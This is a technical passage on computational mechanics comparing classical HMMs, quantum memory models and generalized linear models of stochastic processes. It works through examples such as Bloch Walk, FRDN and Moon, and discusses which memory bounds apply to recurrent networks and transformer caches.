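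The factor $\Gamma^n$ gives a steady decay, and the bracket adds a modulation of strength $V$ that repeats every $N$ steps. A predictor must therefore track the number of steps since the last tick modulo $N$, which gives $N$ causal states. Storing the current state takes 3 bits for $N=8$ and about 10 bits for $N=1000$.

A single qubit is enough for any $N$. To see why, consider the vector

$$v_n=\left(\cos\frac{\pi n}{N},\ \sqrt{1-V}\,\sin\frac{\pi n}{N}\right).$$

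The vector's squared length equals the bracket in $\Phi(n)$. Each step without a tick moves the vector further around an ellipse, and a tick returns it to the start. Rescaled to length one, the vectors can serve as quantum memory states, and they all lie in the same two-dimensional space.

In this case a classical generator needs as much memory as a classical predictor. In any HMM of the process, repeated multiplication by the "no tick" matrix must reproduce an oscillation of period $N$ that fades no faster than the waiting probability. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries can do this only if it contains a cycle whose length is a multiple of $N$, so the HMM needs at least $N$ states.

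If $\pi/N$ is replaced with an angle that is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the oscillation never repeats exactly. A qubit can still generate the process, but no finite HMM can. Riechers and Elliott note that finite quantum models can generate every process that finite HMMs can, and some that finite HMMs can't.

Wu and colleagues tested the periodic version with photons for $N$ from 3 to 8, using polarisation as the memory and the photon's path as the output. They ran two time steps and collected about a million events for each starting state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output probabilities and the exact ones was less than 0.01 bits per symbol, where zero means the distributions are identical.

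Since the photonic model was not exact either, Wu and colleagues compared it with inexact classical models that have a one-bit memory. They calculated a lower bound on the error of any such model, and the photonic model's error was below this bound in every setting. This comparison is more convincing than one with an exact classical model. The experiment would be hard to extend directly to more time steps, because the number of photon paths doubles with each step. Wu and colleagues did check the memory after the two steps and found that it had lost at most about 2% of its fidelity.

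### Quantum generators and the smallest possible dimension

The quantum models described so far are counterparts of unifilar models. A more general quantum generator also produces a hidden label at each step and discards it.

Zonnios, Boyd and Binder (2024), in *Memory-minimal quantum generation of stochastic processes*, use this to generate a three-state process with a two-dimensional memory. For one choice of the parameters, the classical model works as follows:

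- From state A it emits a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- From state B it emits a 0 and moves to A, or emits a 1 and moves to C, again with equal probability.
- From state C it emits a 0 and moves to A with probability 2/3, emits a 0 and moves to B with probability 1/6, or emits a 1 and stays in C with probability 1/6.

The model is not unifilar, since a 0 emitted from A can lead to A or B. No classical HMM of the process has fewer than three states. In the quantum version, the discarded label records the next state. The memory states for A and B have an overlap of 0.5, and the state for C is their sum divided by $\sqrt3$, so the three memory states span only two dimensions.

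It is hard to prove that a quantum model is the smallest possible, because infinitely many models generate any given process. Zonnios and colleagues derive a lower bound from the sum of the squared probabilities of all strings of length $L$, which is the same for every correct model. For each model, this sum depends on $L$ through powers of the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from that model. Because the sums match at every $L$, all the models must have the same distinct non-zero eigenvalues. A quantum model's dimension must be at least the fourth root of the number of these eigenvalues, and a classical model's must be at least the square root.

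Riechers and Elliott give another lower bound. A process's quantum dimension is at least the square root of its linear dimension, which is the size of its smallest GHMM. The four-symbol process reaches this bound, with a linear dimension of four and a quantum dimension of two.

Other processes allow no quantum saving. Riechers and Elliott describe a four-state example in which no causal states merge, so $C_\mu$ equals $E$. For some parameter settings, $E$ is above $\log_2 3$, the most that three quantum dimensions can hold, so any quantum model needs four dimensions, just like the classical one.

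In classical prediction, the same model minimises both the entropy and the dimension of the memory, but in quantum prediction, minimising each can require a different model. Loomis and Crutchfield prove that some processes have no quantum model that is best by every measure of memory, at least among models whose memory states are single vectors rather than mixtures.

### Approximate models

In practice, a smaller model with a slight error may be good enough. *Quantum Dimension Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Sundar and Elliott, 2026) extends an existing quantum compression method to HMMs that are not unifilar, which include most HMMs learned from data. Without changing the number of states, the method adds a label to each output so that the current state, the symbol and the label together determine the next state. It then compresses the quantum model of the labelled process and discards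 the labels.

Sundar and Elliott tried this on an HMM trained on recordings of spoken commands. At memory dimensions below about 20, the compressed quantum models were often orders of magnitude closer to the original than classical models with the same number of states. The quantum error dropped sharply at around 12 dimensions, while the classical error became negligible only at about 22 states. They stress that their classical method is a simple baseline that merges states one pair at a time and looks only one step ahead, so a better classical method could narrow the gap.

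A general quantum state also takes more numbers to store on an ordinary computer than a classical belief of the same dimension. A general 12-dimensional quantum state takes 143 real numbers to describe, while a belief over 12 classical states takes 11. Quantum memory can reduce the size of a quantum device, but that saving disappears when a classical computer has to store the state explicitly.

In *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost*, Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also see the practical use in quantum devices. They point out that storing a dozen 32-bit numbers is trivial for today's computers but would quickly exhaust the memory of a near-future quantum computer. A quantum memory produces samples rather than probabilities, and estimating a probability to within $\epsilon$ by ordinary sampling takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ runs.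 Their method combines compressed quantum models with amplitude estimation, a quantum technique that needs only about $1/\epsilon$ runs.

A numerical test of the method used a random walk around a ring with eight positions and limited both the classical and the quantum model to a memory of dimension four. For 36 sequences with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$, the classical model's average error stayed at about $10^{-6}$ even with unlimited samples. The quantum model's error fell below that after about 20,000 runs. With 16 positions and the same memory, the classical error was $8\times10^{-4}$, and the quantum model's error fell below this after about 3,000 runs.

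These crossing points show that the quantum model has less bias for the same memory dimension, but its estimates of rare events are not yet useful there. At the first crossing, the error was at least a hundred times larger than the probabilities the model was estimating, and at the second it was even larger.

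## Linear dimension: models with real-valued vectors instead of discrete states

A classical computer that runs a quantum model has to store the quantum state as a list of real numbers. The minimum length of this list is a property of the process, and it can differ from the number of classical states or quantum dimensions. To find it, we drop the requirement that the numbers be probabilities or amplitudes.

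A *generalized hidden Markov model* (GHMM) consists of a starting row vector $\eta_0$, a square matrix $T^{(s)}$ for each token and a column vector $\mathbf{1}$. It gives a string the probability

$$\Pr(s_1 s_2 \ldots s_n) = \eta_0\, T^{(s_1)} T^{(s_2)} \cdots T^{(s_n)}\, \mathbf{1}.$$

The formula is the same as for an ordinary HMM, but here the entries can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one if $\eta_0\mathbf{1}=1$ and the sum of the token matrices leaves $\mathbf{1}$ unchanged. The belief update is also the same. When the updated vector has negative entries, it is not a distribution over hidden states, but it still determines all future probabilities.

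Those probabilities must also never be negative. An HMM meets this condition automatically, but a list of real matrices may not. *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* (Monràs and Winter, 2014) points out that no algorithm can decide for every GHMM whether the condition holds. For a particular model, one can prove that it holds by finding a region of vectors that the updates never leave and in which every token has a non-negative probability.

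Computer scientists call these models *weighted automata*, machine-learning researchers call them *observable operator models*, and mathematical physicists call them *quasi-realizations*. *Predictive state representations*, from reinforcement learning, are closely related models in which each coordinate is the probability of a chosen future.

### The rank of a table

The probabilities $\Pr(v\mid u)$ form an infinite table with a row for each past $u$ and a column for each finite future $v$. Pasts with identical rows belong to the same causal state. The *linear dimension* of the process is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be written as weighted sums, with weights that may be negative.

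For the perturbed coin, the rank is two, the same as the number of causal states. For Mess3, the matrix has infinitely many different rows, but each is a mixture of the three forecasts that an observer who knew the hidden state would make, so the rank is only three.

No GHMM can be smaller than the rank. In a GHMM with vectors of length $n$,

$$\Pr(v\mid u)=\eta^{(u)}\left(T^{(v)}\mathbf{1}\right),$$

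where $\eta^{(u)}$ is the vector after past $u$, and $T^{(v)}$ is the product of the matrices for the tokens in $v$. The first factor depends only on the past and the second only on the future. The whole table is then a product of a matrix with $n$ columns and a matrix with $n$ rows, so its rank is at most $n$.

A GHMM as small as the rank always exists. If the rank is $r$, one can choose $r$ pasts and $r$ futures whose block of the table, $F$, is invertible. A second block, $F^{(s)}$, holds the probabilities that these pasts give to token $s$ followed by each of these futures. The matrices $T^{(s)}=F^{(s)}F^{-1}$ then generate the process. For the coin with flip probability 0.2, one can take heads and tails as the pasts, and the empty future (probability 1) and heads as the futures:

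$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad F^{(H)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.64\\0.2&0.16\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(H)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the matrix for heads in the coin's usual HMM. For other processes, the same recipe can produce negative entries.

The table contains only probabilities of observable strings, so its rank doesn't depend on which model someone started from. Monràs and Winter also show that any two linear models of the same process that have the smallest size differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. Their result extends an earlier theorem about HMMs, and the proof shows how to shrink a larger model by removing the directions that no past can reach and those that don't affect any future.

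The set of belief vectors of a process therefore has a single shape, up to stretching, shearing and rotation. A linear probe can undo these changes, so it is reasonable to use one to look for that shape in a network. The condition $\eta\mathbf{1}=1$ removes one degree of freedom, so the beliefs of a process with linear dimension three lie in a plane.

Linear dimension is much easier to compute than the classical or quantum minimum. Monràs and Winter note that the probabilities of strings of length $2r-1$ are enough to construct the smallest linear model efficiently. They describe the general problem of finding the smallest HMM as open. Every HMM is also a GHMM, so an HMM needs at least as many states as the linear dimension.

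### A quantum model as a linear model

The belief of a quantum model with $d$ dimensions is a $d\times d$ density matrix. Its diagonal contains $d$ real numbers. The $d(d-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal are complex numbers, and the entries below are their conjugates. The matrix therefore takes $d+d(d-1)=d^2$ real numbers to write down.

Before rescaling, each token changes these numbers linearly, and the token's probability is the trace of the result, which is also linear. Writing the density matrix as a row vector thus turns the quantum model into a GHMM of size $d^2$. The smallest GHMM cannot be larger than this one, so

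$$\text{linear dimension}\le d^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\ge\sqrt{\text{linear dimension}}.$$

This is the proof of Riechers and Elliott's square-root bound. The same conversion lets them test whether two quantum models generate the same process. If both are qubit models, comparing the probabilities of all seven-token strings is enough.

The density matrix of a qubit has the form

$$\rho=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1+z&x-iy\\x+iy&1-z\end{pmatrix},$$

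where $(x,y,z)$ is a point in a ball of radius 1, known as the Bloch ball. The states on its surface are single vectors like those in the photon experiments. The points inside are mixtures, and the centre represents complete uncertainty.

Riechers and colleagues designed a process called *Bloch Walk* around this picture. It has four tokens. From the centre, tokens 0 and 1 move the belief up and down the $z$ axis, and tokens 2 and 3 move it in the two directions along the $x$ axis. The update for token 0 is $K_0\rho K_0$, rescaled to trace one, with

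$$K_0=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha+\beta&0\\0&\alpha-\beta\end{pmatrix}.$$

For token 1, the two diagonal entries trade places. The matrices for tokens 2 and 3 do the same along the $x$ axis.

Riechers and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\sqrt{51}$ in their experiments. The diagonal entries of $K_0$ are then about 0.565 and −0.426. Squaring them gives the probability of a 0, which is 0.319 at the top of the ball and 0.181 at the bottom. At the centre, all four tokens have probability 0.25.

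The $y$ coordinate starts at zero and stays there, so the vector $(1,x,z)$ contains the whole belief. The matrices for tokens 0 and 2 are

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0&0.0687\\0&-0.2404&0\\0.0687&0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.0687&0\\0.0687&0.25&0\\0&0&-0.2404\end{pmatrix}.$$

Tokens 1 and 3 have the same matrices with the sign of 0.0687 reversed. The column $\mathbf{1}$ is $(1,0,0)$, which picks out the first entry.

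Before seeing any tokens, an observer holds the vector $(1,0,0)$. If a 0 arrives, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(0.25,0,0.0687)$. The first entry is the probability of that token, and dividing the vector by it gives $(1,0,0.275)$. The probability of another 0 is now $0.25+0.0687\times0.275\approx0.269$. A second 0 moves the belief to $z\approx0.511$, and further zeros bring it closer to the surface of the ball but never onto it.

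If a 2 follows the first 0, the belief moves to $x\approx0.275$, and the entry −0.2404 changes $z$ from 0.275 to about −0.264. A 1 is then more likely (26.8%) than a 0 (23.2%). So the first 0 initially makes another 0 more likely, but makes it less likely once a 2 has followed.

Bloch Walk has linear dimension three, so two coordinates are enough to specify any belief. Infinitely many beliefs can arise, as with Mess3, but no finite HMM can generate Bloch Walk.

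### Corners, curves and the order of the model classes

Every process with a finite HMM has a finite quantum model, and every process with a finite quantum model has a finite GHMM. Neither statement works in reverse, as Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022), in *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*, establish by completing the chain of proofs. In symbols,

$$\text{finite HMM}\subsetneq\text{finite quantum model}\subsetneq\text{finite GHMM}.$$

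The word "finite" is essential here, since an HMM with infinitely many states can generate any process.

The three classes differ in the shape of the region that holds the beliefs. This region must be convex, its points must give non-negative probabilities to all futures, and updating on any token must keep beliefs inside it. A theorem from 1963 shows that a finite HMM exists exactly when some such region has finitely many corners. The corners can serve as hidden states. Each token maps a corner to a weighted combination of corners, and the weights are the probabilities of emitting the token and moving to each state. For Mess3, the triangle of beliefs is such a region.

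Monràs and Winter used this geometry to find the first process that a finite quantum system can generate and a finite HMM cannot. At each step, a qubit is either measured or rotated by a fixed angle about one of three axes. The token records which event occurred and the result of any measurement. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, combinations of the three rotations come arbitrarily close to every possible rotation. All of these rotations leave a ball unchanged, but no region with finitely many corners is unchanged by all of them.

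In Bloch Walk, the token pair 02 acts as a rotation, although no single token does. Apart from an overall shrinkage, the product $T^{(0)}T^{(2)}$ is a rotation by about 177.7° in suitable coordinates. The cosine of half that angle is exactly 1/50. An angle that is a rational fraction of a full turn can have a rational cosine only if the cosine is 0, ±1/2 or ±1, so repeating the pair never returns the belief exactly to its starting point. A region that this rotation maps into itself would need infinitely many corners, which rules out a finite HMM.

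### FRDN: four linear dimensions and a hidden rhythm

The process named *FRDN*, after Fox, Rubin, Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni, is older than the quantum theory of these models. It has two tokens, a and b. After each a comes a run of exactly $\ell\ge1$ b's with probability

$$h_\ell=\lambda^\ell\sin^2(\ell\alpha/2),$$

and otherwise another a follows at once. In their experiments, Riechers and colleagues used $\lambda=0.49$ and $\alpha=2000$ radians, which is about 0.31 of a turn beyond 318 full turns. With these settings, an a has another a directly after it 39% of the time, one b 34% of the time and two b's 21% of the time. A run of exactly three b's has a probability of only 0.6%, while a run of four has 2.7%.

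The original definition used a classical counter with no upper limit. The counter jumps to a random number $\ell$ after each a, then counts down while the process emits b's. The process nevertheless has a linear dimension of only four. The matrix for b multiplies one coordinate by zero, shrinks the other three by the factor $\lambda$, and rotates two of those three through the angle $\alpha$.

A finite HMM cannot implement such a turn if $\alpha$ is an irrational fraction of a full turn. This follows from the same Perron-Frobenius argument as for the ticking process that needs only one qubit. If $\alpha$ is a rational fraction $s/t$ of a full turn, in lowest terms, a finite HMM exists but needs at least $t$ states.

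Fanizza and colleagues found that FRDN, which has a finite GHMM but no finite HMM, does have a finite quantum model, with a memory of three quantum dimensions (a *qutrit*). The square-root bound rules out only a one-dimensional quantum memory.

Fanizza and colleagues also examined how noise affects the classical obstacle. They took a one-qubit relative of FRDN and replaced the qubit's state with a random one a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, which can make a finite HMM possible. Even if a finite HMM exists for every angle, some angles require a number of states that grows at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ as the noise becomes small. This result applies to exact models of the noisy process, and they leave open what happens if the classical model may be slightly wrong.

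### Moon: no finite quantum model

To separate quantum models from general linear ones, Fanizza and colleagues constructed a process that Riechers and colleagues later named *Moon*. It has three tokens, and token a resets the memory. After that, the belief vector is proportional to

$$(e^{t},\,-1-t,\,-1),$$

where $t$ is 0 right after the reset. Each b adds 1 to $t$, and each c subtracts $\ln2$, or about 0.693. The order of the b's and c's makes no difference to the belief, only their numbers.

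The probability of another $a$ has the factor $e^t-1-t$, which is zero at $t=0$ and positive everywhere else, so one $a$ never directly follows another. The token after an $a$ is $b$ with probability 0.854 or $c$ with probability 0.146. After $ab$, the probability of an $a$ is about 0.057.

Because $\ln2$ is irrational, the right numbers of b's and c's bring $t$ arbitrarily close to any real number, so the beliefs trace out an entire exponential curve. Fanizza and colleagues chose the remaining parameters so that only one closed region meets the conditions for a GHMM, and this curve forms its boundary.

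In any finite quantum model, a finite list of polynomial inequalities describes the region of allowed beliefs. This follows from the conditions for a valid density matrix, and it remains true after a linear map to fewer coordinates. No such list can describe an exponential curve, so Moon has no finite quantum model, although its linear dimension is three.

Physicists call a model like this *post-quantum* because one can read its vectors as the states of a hypothetical physical theory that goes beyond quantum mechanics. Fanizza and colleagues say their exponential region has no clear physical interpretation so far. An ordinary computer can still run the model by multiplying a three-number vector by a 3×3 matrix and rescaling the result, with an error that depends on how many digits it keeps.

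### When a real vector saves dimensions

One qubit replaces the four classical states of the four-symbol process, in which any symbol except the latest can come next. The four qubit states form a regular tetrahedron, which takes three real coordinates to describe. This matches the process's linear dimension of four, because normalization fixes one coordinate. The classical belief vectors, $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, also form a regular tetrahedron, and their entries sum to one, which again leaves three free coordinates. A computer that stores the belief as a real vector therefore needs three coordinates for either the quantum or the classical representation.

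The three-state process that Zonnios and colleagues generate with one qubit also has a linear dimension of three, equal to its number of classical states. After a 1, the model is certainly in state C. After one or two further zeros, it is in either A or B, with different probabilities in each case. These three distributions over states are linearly independent, and the probabilities of short future sequences distinguish all three directions.

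A real-valued vector needs fewer dimensions than the smallest HMM has states when no region with as few corners as the linear dimension both contains the beliefs and is closed under the updates. If the beliefs lie in a plane, such a region would have to be a triangle, and in three-dimensional space it would have to be a tetrahedron. The beliefs of Bloch Walk and Moon lie in a plane, but both need a region with a curved edge, so a triangle won't work.

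The ticking process with $N$ causal states is a finite example. The probability that a wait lasts $n$ steps combines a steady decay, which takes one coordinate, with an oscillation, which takes two. For $N=1000$, the linear dimension is therefore three, while the smallest HMM needs 1,000 states. Normalization fixes one coordinate in each model, so a full probability distribution over the HMM's states has 999 free coordinates, while the smallest linear model has two.

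| Process | Causal states | Smallest HMM | Quantum dimensions | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed coin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple non-unifilar source | infinitely many | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mess3 | infinitely many | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Three-state process of Zonnios and colleagues | infinitely many | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four-symbol process | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ticking process, $N=1000$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
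| Bloch Walk | infinitely many | none | 2 | 3 |
| FRDN, irrational angle | infinitely many | none | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Moon | infinitely many | none | none | 3 |

"None" means no finite model exists, and "2 or 3" means the known model has three dimensions but the square-root bound allows two.

A network that represents Mess3 with two free coordinates uses no fewer coordinates than a program that applies Bayes' rule to the three-state HMM. Bloch Walk, FRDN and Moon are stronger test cases because no finite HMM generates them.

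Negative entries can also lower a measure of entropy, but for a different reason. Onggadinata and colleagues split each causal state into several copies and allow negative probabilities for moving between them. This lowers the *collision entropy*, $-\log_2\sum_i\pi_i^2$, to a matching version of the excess entropy, but the extra states make the model's vectors longer. The saving in Bloch Walk is a shorter vector, which doesn't determine how many bits each coordinate takes.

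Linear dimension is a minimum only for models that keep the belief in one vector and read the probability of every future from it linearly. After a reset, the belief in Moon depends on the single number $t$, so a program could store $t$ alone and compute the exponential to make a forecast. If a process is made of independent parts, separate vectors for the parts can together be much shorter than one vector for the whole.

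## Which bounds apply to a network

Linear dimension limits how few coordinates a linear belief vector can have. The statistical complexity $C_\mu$ limits something else, the entropy of a classical predictor's memory. Whether a network has to respect that limit depends on three assumptions. For a recurrent network they are:

1. The hidden state is a fixed function of the tokens so far. The weights and the starting state stay the same, and nothing random enters the computation.
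2. The outputs equal the true next-token probabilities after every past.
3. Each new hidden state depends only on the old one and the latest token.

The last two assumptions together make the hidden state sufficient for the whole future, by the theorem of Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi. So if two pasts lead to the same activation vector $h$, they give the same probabilities to every future and belong to the same causal state $S$. The activation vector therefore determines the causal state, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable:

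$$H[h]\ \ge\ H[S]=C_\mu .$$

The inequality for networks follows from Shalizi and Crutchfield's minimality theorem, with the activation vector as the rival state. It does not rest on measurements of any trained network.

The ε-machine also has the fewest states of any finite predictive model, as Loomis and Crutchfield note, so an exact network needs at least as many distinct activation vectors as the process has causal states. This hardly restricts the number of coordinates. For the ticking process with 1,000 causal states, a network can represent the states as 1,000 different points in a plane, which uses two coordinates but still 1,000 states.

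### Overlapping activations

Suppose a network stores the two causal states of the perturbed coin (flip probability 0.2) as the vectors (0.894, 0.447) after heads and (0.447, 0.894) after tails. These are the amplitudes of the quantum memory, so the average of their outer products is the qubit's density matrix, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1. The qubit needs only 0.469 bits, the entropy of this matrix, but it does not follow that the network needs so little.

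But subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0.447 after heads and −0.447 after tails. This recovers the latest face without error and leaves the vector intact, whereas the best measurement on the qubit identifies the face only 80% of the time. The vector therefore has two perfectly distinguishable states, each occurring half the time, so it stores 1 bit.

For activations, 0.469 describes how unevenly their squared length is spread over directions. 90% of it lies along the diagonal (1, 1), where the two vectors have the same component, so that direction contains no information about the coin. The other 10% lies along (1, −1) and contains the entire bit. Compressing the activations by keeping only the direction with the larger eigenvalue would therefore erase the memory.

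Storing many coins together does not reduce the classical memory needed per coin. The latest faces of a thousand independent coins are a thousand fair, independent bits, and no classical code can store them without loss in fewer than a thousand bits on average. A quantum memory needs about 469 qubits for the same coins, because the quantum states that encode them can be compressed jointly.

### Approximate prediction

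Trained networks never predict exactly, and a small error can make a large difference to the memory they need. *Predictive rate-distortion* theory deals with this trade-off. Marzen and Crutchfield measure the predictive loss of a memory $R$ by the information about the future that it misses,

$$d = E - I[R;\text{future}] .$$

A classical memory limited to the quantum model's 0.469 bits can at best keep a copy of the coin's latest face with an error rate of about 12%. A forecaster who reads this copy gives odds of about 73:27 instead of 80:20 and gets 0.155 of the 0.278 bits that the past contains about the future. The missing 0.123 bits are extra prediction loss on every toss. Achieving even this much requires coding many coins together. A deterministic network that handles a single coin must either represent the two faces separately, which takes 1 bit, or merge them and lose all 0.278 bits.

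The trade-off is more favourable when $C_\mu$ is infinite. For Mess3, Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into small cells and use the cell as the memory state. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, so the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the cells. Only cells that contain part of the fractal count, which gives

$$\text{number of states}\lesssim\left(\frac1d\right)^{\dim_0},\qquad H[R]\lesssim \dim_1\,\log\frac1d .$$

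Here $\dim_0$ is the fractal's box-counting dimension. The information dimension $\dim_1$ weights each cell by its probability and is never larger than $\dim_0$. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.05, where $\dim_0$ is about 1.9, a tenfold reduction in loss takes at most about 80 times as many states, or 6.3 more bits. These are upper bounds for small losses, so a better choice of states might need fewer. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) later established that the information dimension is exactly the rate at which the entropy of the causal states diverges as the cells shrink.

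So a network can approximate Mess3 well with finite memory, but so can any ordinary program that rounds its beliefs.

When the number of causal states is finite, approximation means merging some of them or blurring the differences between them. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) computes the trade-off between memory and error by first finding the causal states and then compressing them. As the allowed error falls, the memory gains new predictive features in a series of abrupt transitions.

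Limited training data also restricts how many states are worth including in a predictor. Marzen and Crutchfield estimate that $T$ observed tokens leave an uncertainty of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the predictive loss, so there is no reason to add states that reduce the loss by less than this. For the Mess3 example, the number of states worth including grows no faster than about $T^{0.95}$. For the simple non-unifilar source, they expected only logarithmic growth, and a Bayesian search over possible ε-machines confirmed this.

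Quantum models keep their memory advantage over classical models when both are allowed to be inexact. Banchi (2023), in *Accuracy vs Memory Advantage in the Quantum Simulation of Stochastic Processes*, compressed quantum and classical versions of the same ε-machines and found that the quantum versions reached the same accuracy with less memory. Quantum models trained directly on data under a memory limit were also more accurate than classical ones. However, a network that stored the quantum amplitudes as ordinary numbers would not get the entropy saving.

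### Noise and private randomness

Noise in the activations makes different vectors hard to tell apart, as quantum overlap does for quantum states, but it also loses predictive information. Suppose the noise lets a reader of the coin network's memory identify the latest face correctly 80% of the time, as with the qubit. The reader can then give the next face odds of only 68:32, which captures 0.096 of the 0.278 available bits.

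A network that forecasts exactly cannot save memory this way. If its forecasts are correct after every past and for every value of the noise, two pasts with different futures cannot produce the same noisy vector. So the vector still determines the causal state, and the noise can only add entropy.

Outputting the noisy reading as the next face is the one way to use it without making the odds wrong. The reading matches the latest face 80% of the time, as the process requires. But this is generation rather than prediction, and the noise has determined the next face in advance. The two-state generator that Ruebeck and colleagues found for this coin uses randomness in a similar way to reduce its state entropy to 0.954 bits. Onggadinata and colleagues note that in the cases where physicists know the best classical generator, its memory is still strictly larger than $E$.

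Could a network that makes private random draws get below $C_\mu$ in this way? An observer who forecasts from the state of the coin's small generator does badly, and the training penalty rules out a gain for other processes too. Suppose the network gives the next token probability $p_r$ when its private draw is $r$. Because the negative logarithm is convex,

$$\mathbb{E}_r[-\log p_r]\ \ge\ -\log \mathbb{E}_r[p_r].$$

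The right side is the penalty for the average of the forecasts over all draws, so a network never does better by forecasting from one draw than from the average. The two sides are equal only if every draw gives the same forecast.

A language model writes text by drawing each token at random from its output probabilities and appending it to the input. The network's state is therefore still a function of the visible tokens, and if its probabilities are exact, $C_\mu$ is a lower bound on its memory during generation as well.

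### Beliefs about a smaller generator

A network whose state changes deterministically with each token is unifilar. One can treat each activation vector it reaches as an HMM state whose emission probabilities are the network's outputs. A non-unifilar generator can be much smaller, but the network cannot implement it.

In the simple non-unifilar source, you can't tell from a 0 whether the generator has moved from A to B, so no deterministic update can follow its state. An exact network can only track the probability of each state, which takes at least 2.71 bits, compared with the generator's 1 bit. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023) calls a non-unifilar HMM "little more than a process generator" for this reason.

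The three corners of the Mess3 belief triangle are the states of the generator, so they don't measure the network's memory. The network's exact beliefs have infinite entropy, although each belief can be described with few coordinates, one for the simple non-unifilar source and two for Mess3.

### Finite precision

A network on a chip is a finite classical circuit, although Riechers and colleagues write that "there is no finite classical circuit that would do the job" their networks do. A belief vector with three 32-bit entries has 96 bits, so it has at most $2^{96}$ states, or about $8\times10^{28}$. A larger network has more states, but still finitely many.

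The two statements are compatible if "the job" means producing the process exactly. A recurrent network with finite precision is a finite unifilar HMM, so any process it generates has a finite HMM. Bloch Walk and Moon have no finite HMM, so the network can only approximate them. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge this when they add that networks learn these representations "up to floating-point machine precision".

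In Bloch Walk, for example, repeating the token pair 02 rotates the belief without ever returning it exactly to its starting point. But a recurrent network with $2^{96}$ possible states must revisit one of them after at most $2^{96}$ repetitions of the pair, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. At a billion tokens per second, reaching this limit would take trillions of years, though rounding could produce a cycle much sooner.

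Whether small rounding errors stay small is a separate matter, and depends on the process. Each Mess3 update shrinks old errors to at most 17/19 of their size, in the distance based on ratios of probabilities. If every step adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$, the total never exceeds

$$\epsilon\left(1+\tfrac{17}{19}+\left(\tfrac{17}{19}\right)^2+\cdots\right)=9.5\,\epsilon .$$

Bloch Walk has no such guarantee for every sequence. Each token maps the disc of beliefs onto the whole disc, so it cannot bring all beliefs closer together. Along the vertical axis, a 0 multiplies distances by 0.57 near the top of the disc and by 1.76 near the bottom. Stretching is less likely because a 0 is less probable near the bottom, but an unusual run of tokens could still magnify an error for a while.

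A rounded network is a very large finite automaton, but it is easy to build because nobody has to write down its $2^{96}$ states. A transition table would need a row for each state, whereas the linear model of Bloch Walk or Moon needs only one 3×3 matrix per token and a rescaling step.

A short vector can take more bits than the classical minimum. The smallest predictor of the ticking process with 1,000 causal states needs about 10 bits, while two 32-bit coordinates take 64. Coarser rounding could still keep the 1,000 states distinct, but an exact network needs at least 1,000 distinguishable states.

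### One recurrent state or a growing cache

In a recurrent network, the hidden state is the only memory, so the entropy bound applies directly to it. In a transformer, the vector at the latest position is only part of what the network can use. Each attention layer also computes two vectors for every token: a *key*, used to compute how much attention the token gets, and a *value*, which contains the content to pass on. During generation, software usually caches these vectors to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows by the same amount with each token until the context window is full.

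While the cache grows, its present contents and the next token determine its next contents, so it meets the same recursive condition as the hidden state of a recurrent network. The bound therefore applies to the cache as a whole, but not to the residual stream at a single position, which only has to produce the next-token probabilities. Other information that later tokens depend on can remain at earlier positions.

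The cache can hold far more information than $C_\mu$. Suppose a transformer reads the last ten faces of the coin, and all ten can be recovered from its cache. The first face contributes 1 bit of entropy and each of the other nine contributes 0.722 bits, for a total of 7.5 bits. With a window of 1,000 faces, the total is 722 bits. The coin's causal state is just the latest face, so 1 bit would be enough in either case.

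The cache's entropy also has an upper limit. The cache is a function of the tokens in the window, so its entropy cannot exceed the entropy of those tokens, however many floating-point numbers it contains. Ten Mess3 tokens can form at most $3^{10}$ sequences, so the limit is at most 15.8 bits.

Marzen and Crutchfield's results allow a comparison between storing recent tokens and storing a rounded belief. If the loss from cutting off the past after $L$ tokens falls as $e^{-\lambda L}$, a memory of raw tokens needs an entropy of about

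$$H[R]\approx\frac{h_\mu}{\lambda}\log\frac1d ,$$

where $h_\mu$ is the entropy per token that remains when the whole past is known. The corresponding factor for rounded beliefs is at most $\dim_1$. Old tokens can stay relevant for a very long time, in which case $\lambda$ is close to zero and a memory of raw tokens becomes expensive. This can happen even when the process has finitely many causal states, and a predictor that tracks those states then needs only a fixed amount of memory.

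Shai and colleagues suspected that the residual stream needs at least one dimension for each state of the smallest generator. The cache weakens this limit, because a transformer could in principle predict well with a narrower stream by recomputing what it needs from earlier positions.

### Neurons for an automaton with N states

Another measure of size is the number of neurons, which computer scientists studied long before anyone looked for belief states in networks. They usually ask how many on/off neurons a recurrent network needs to run any given automaton with $N$ states. The simplest design has one neuron for every pair of state and input symbol, so the number of neurons grows in proportion to $N$.

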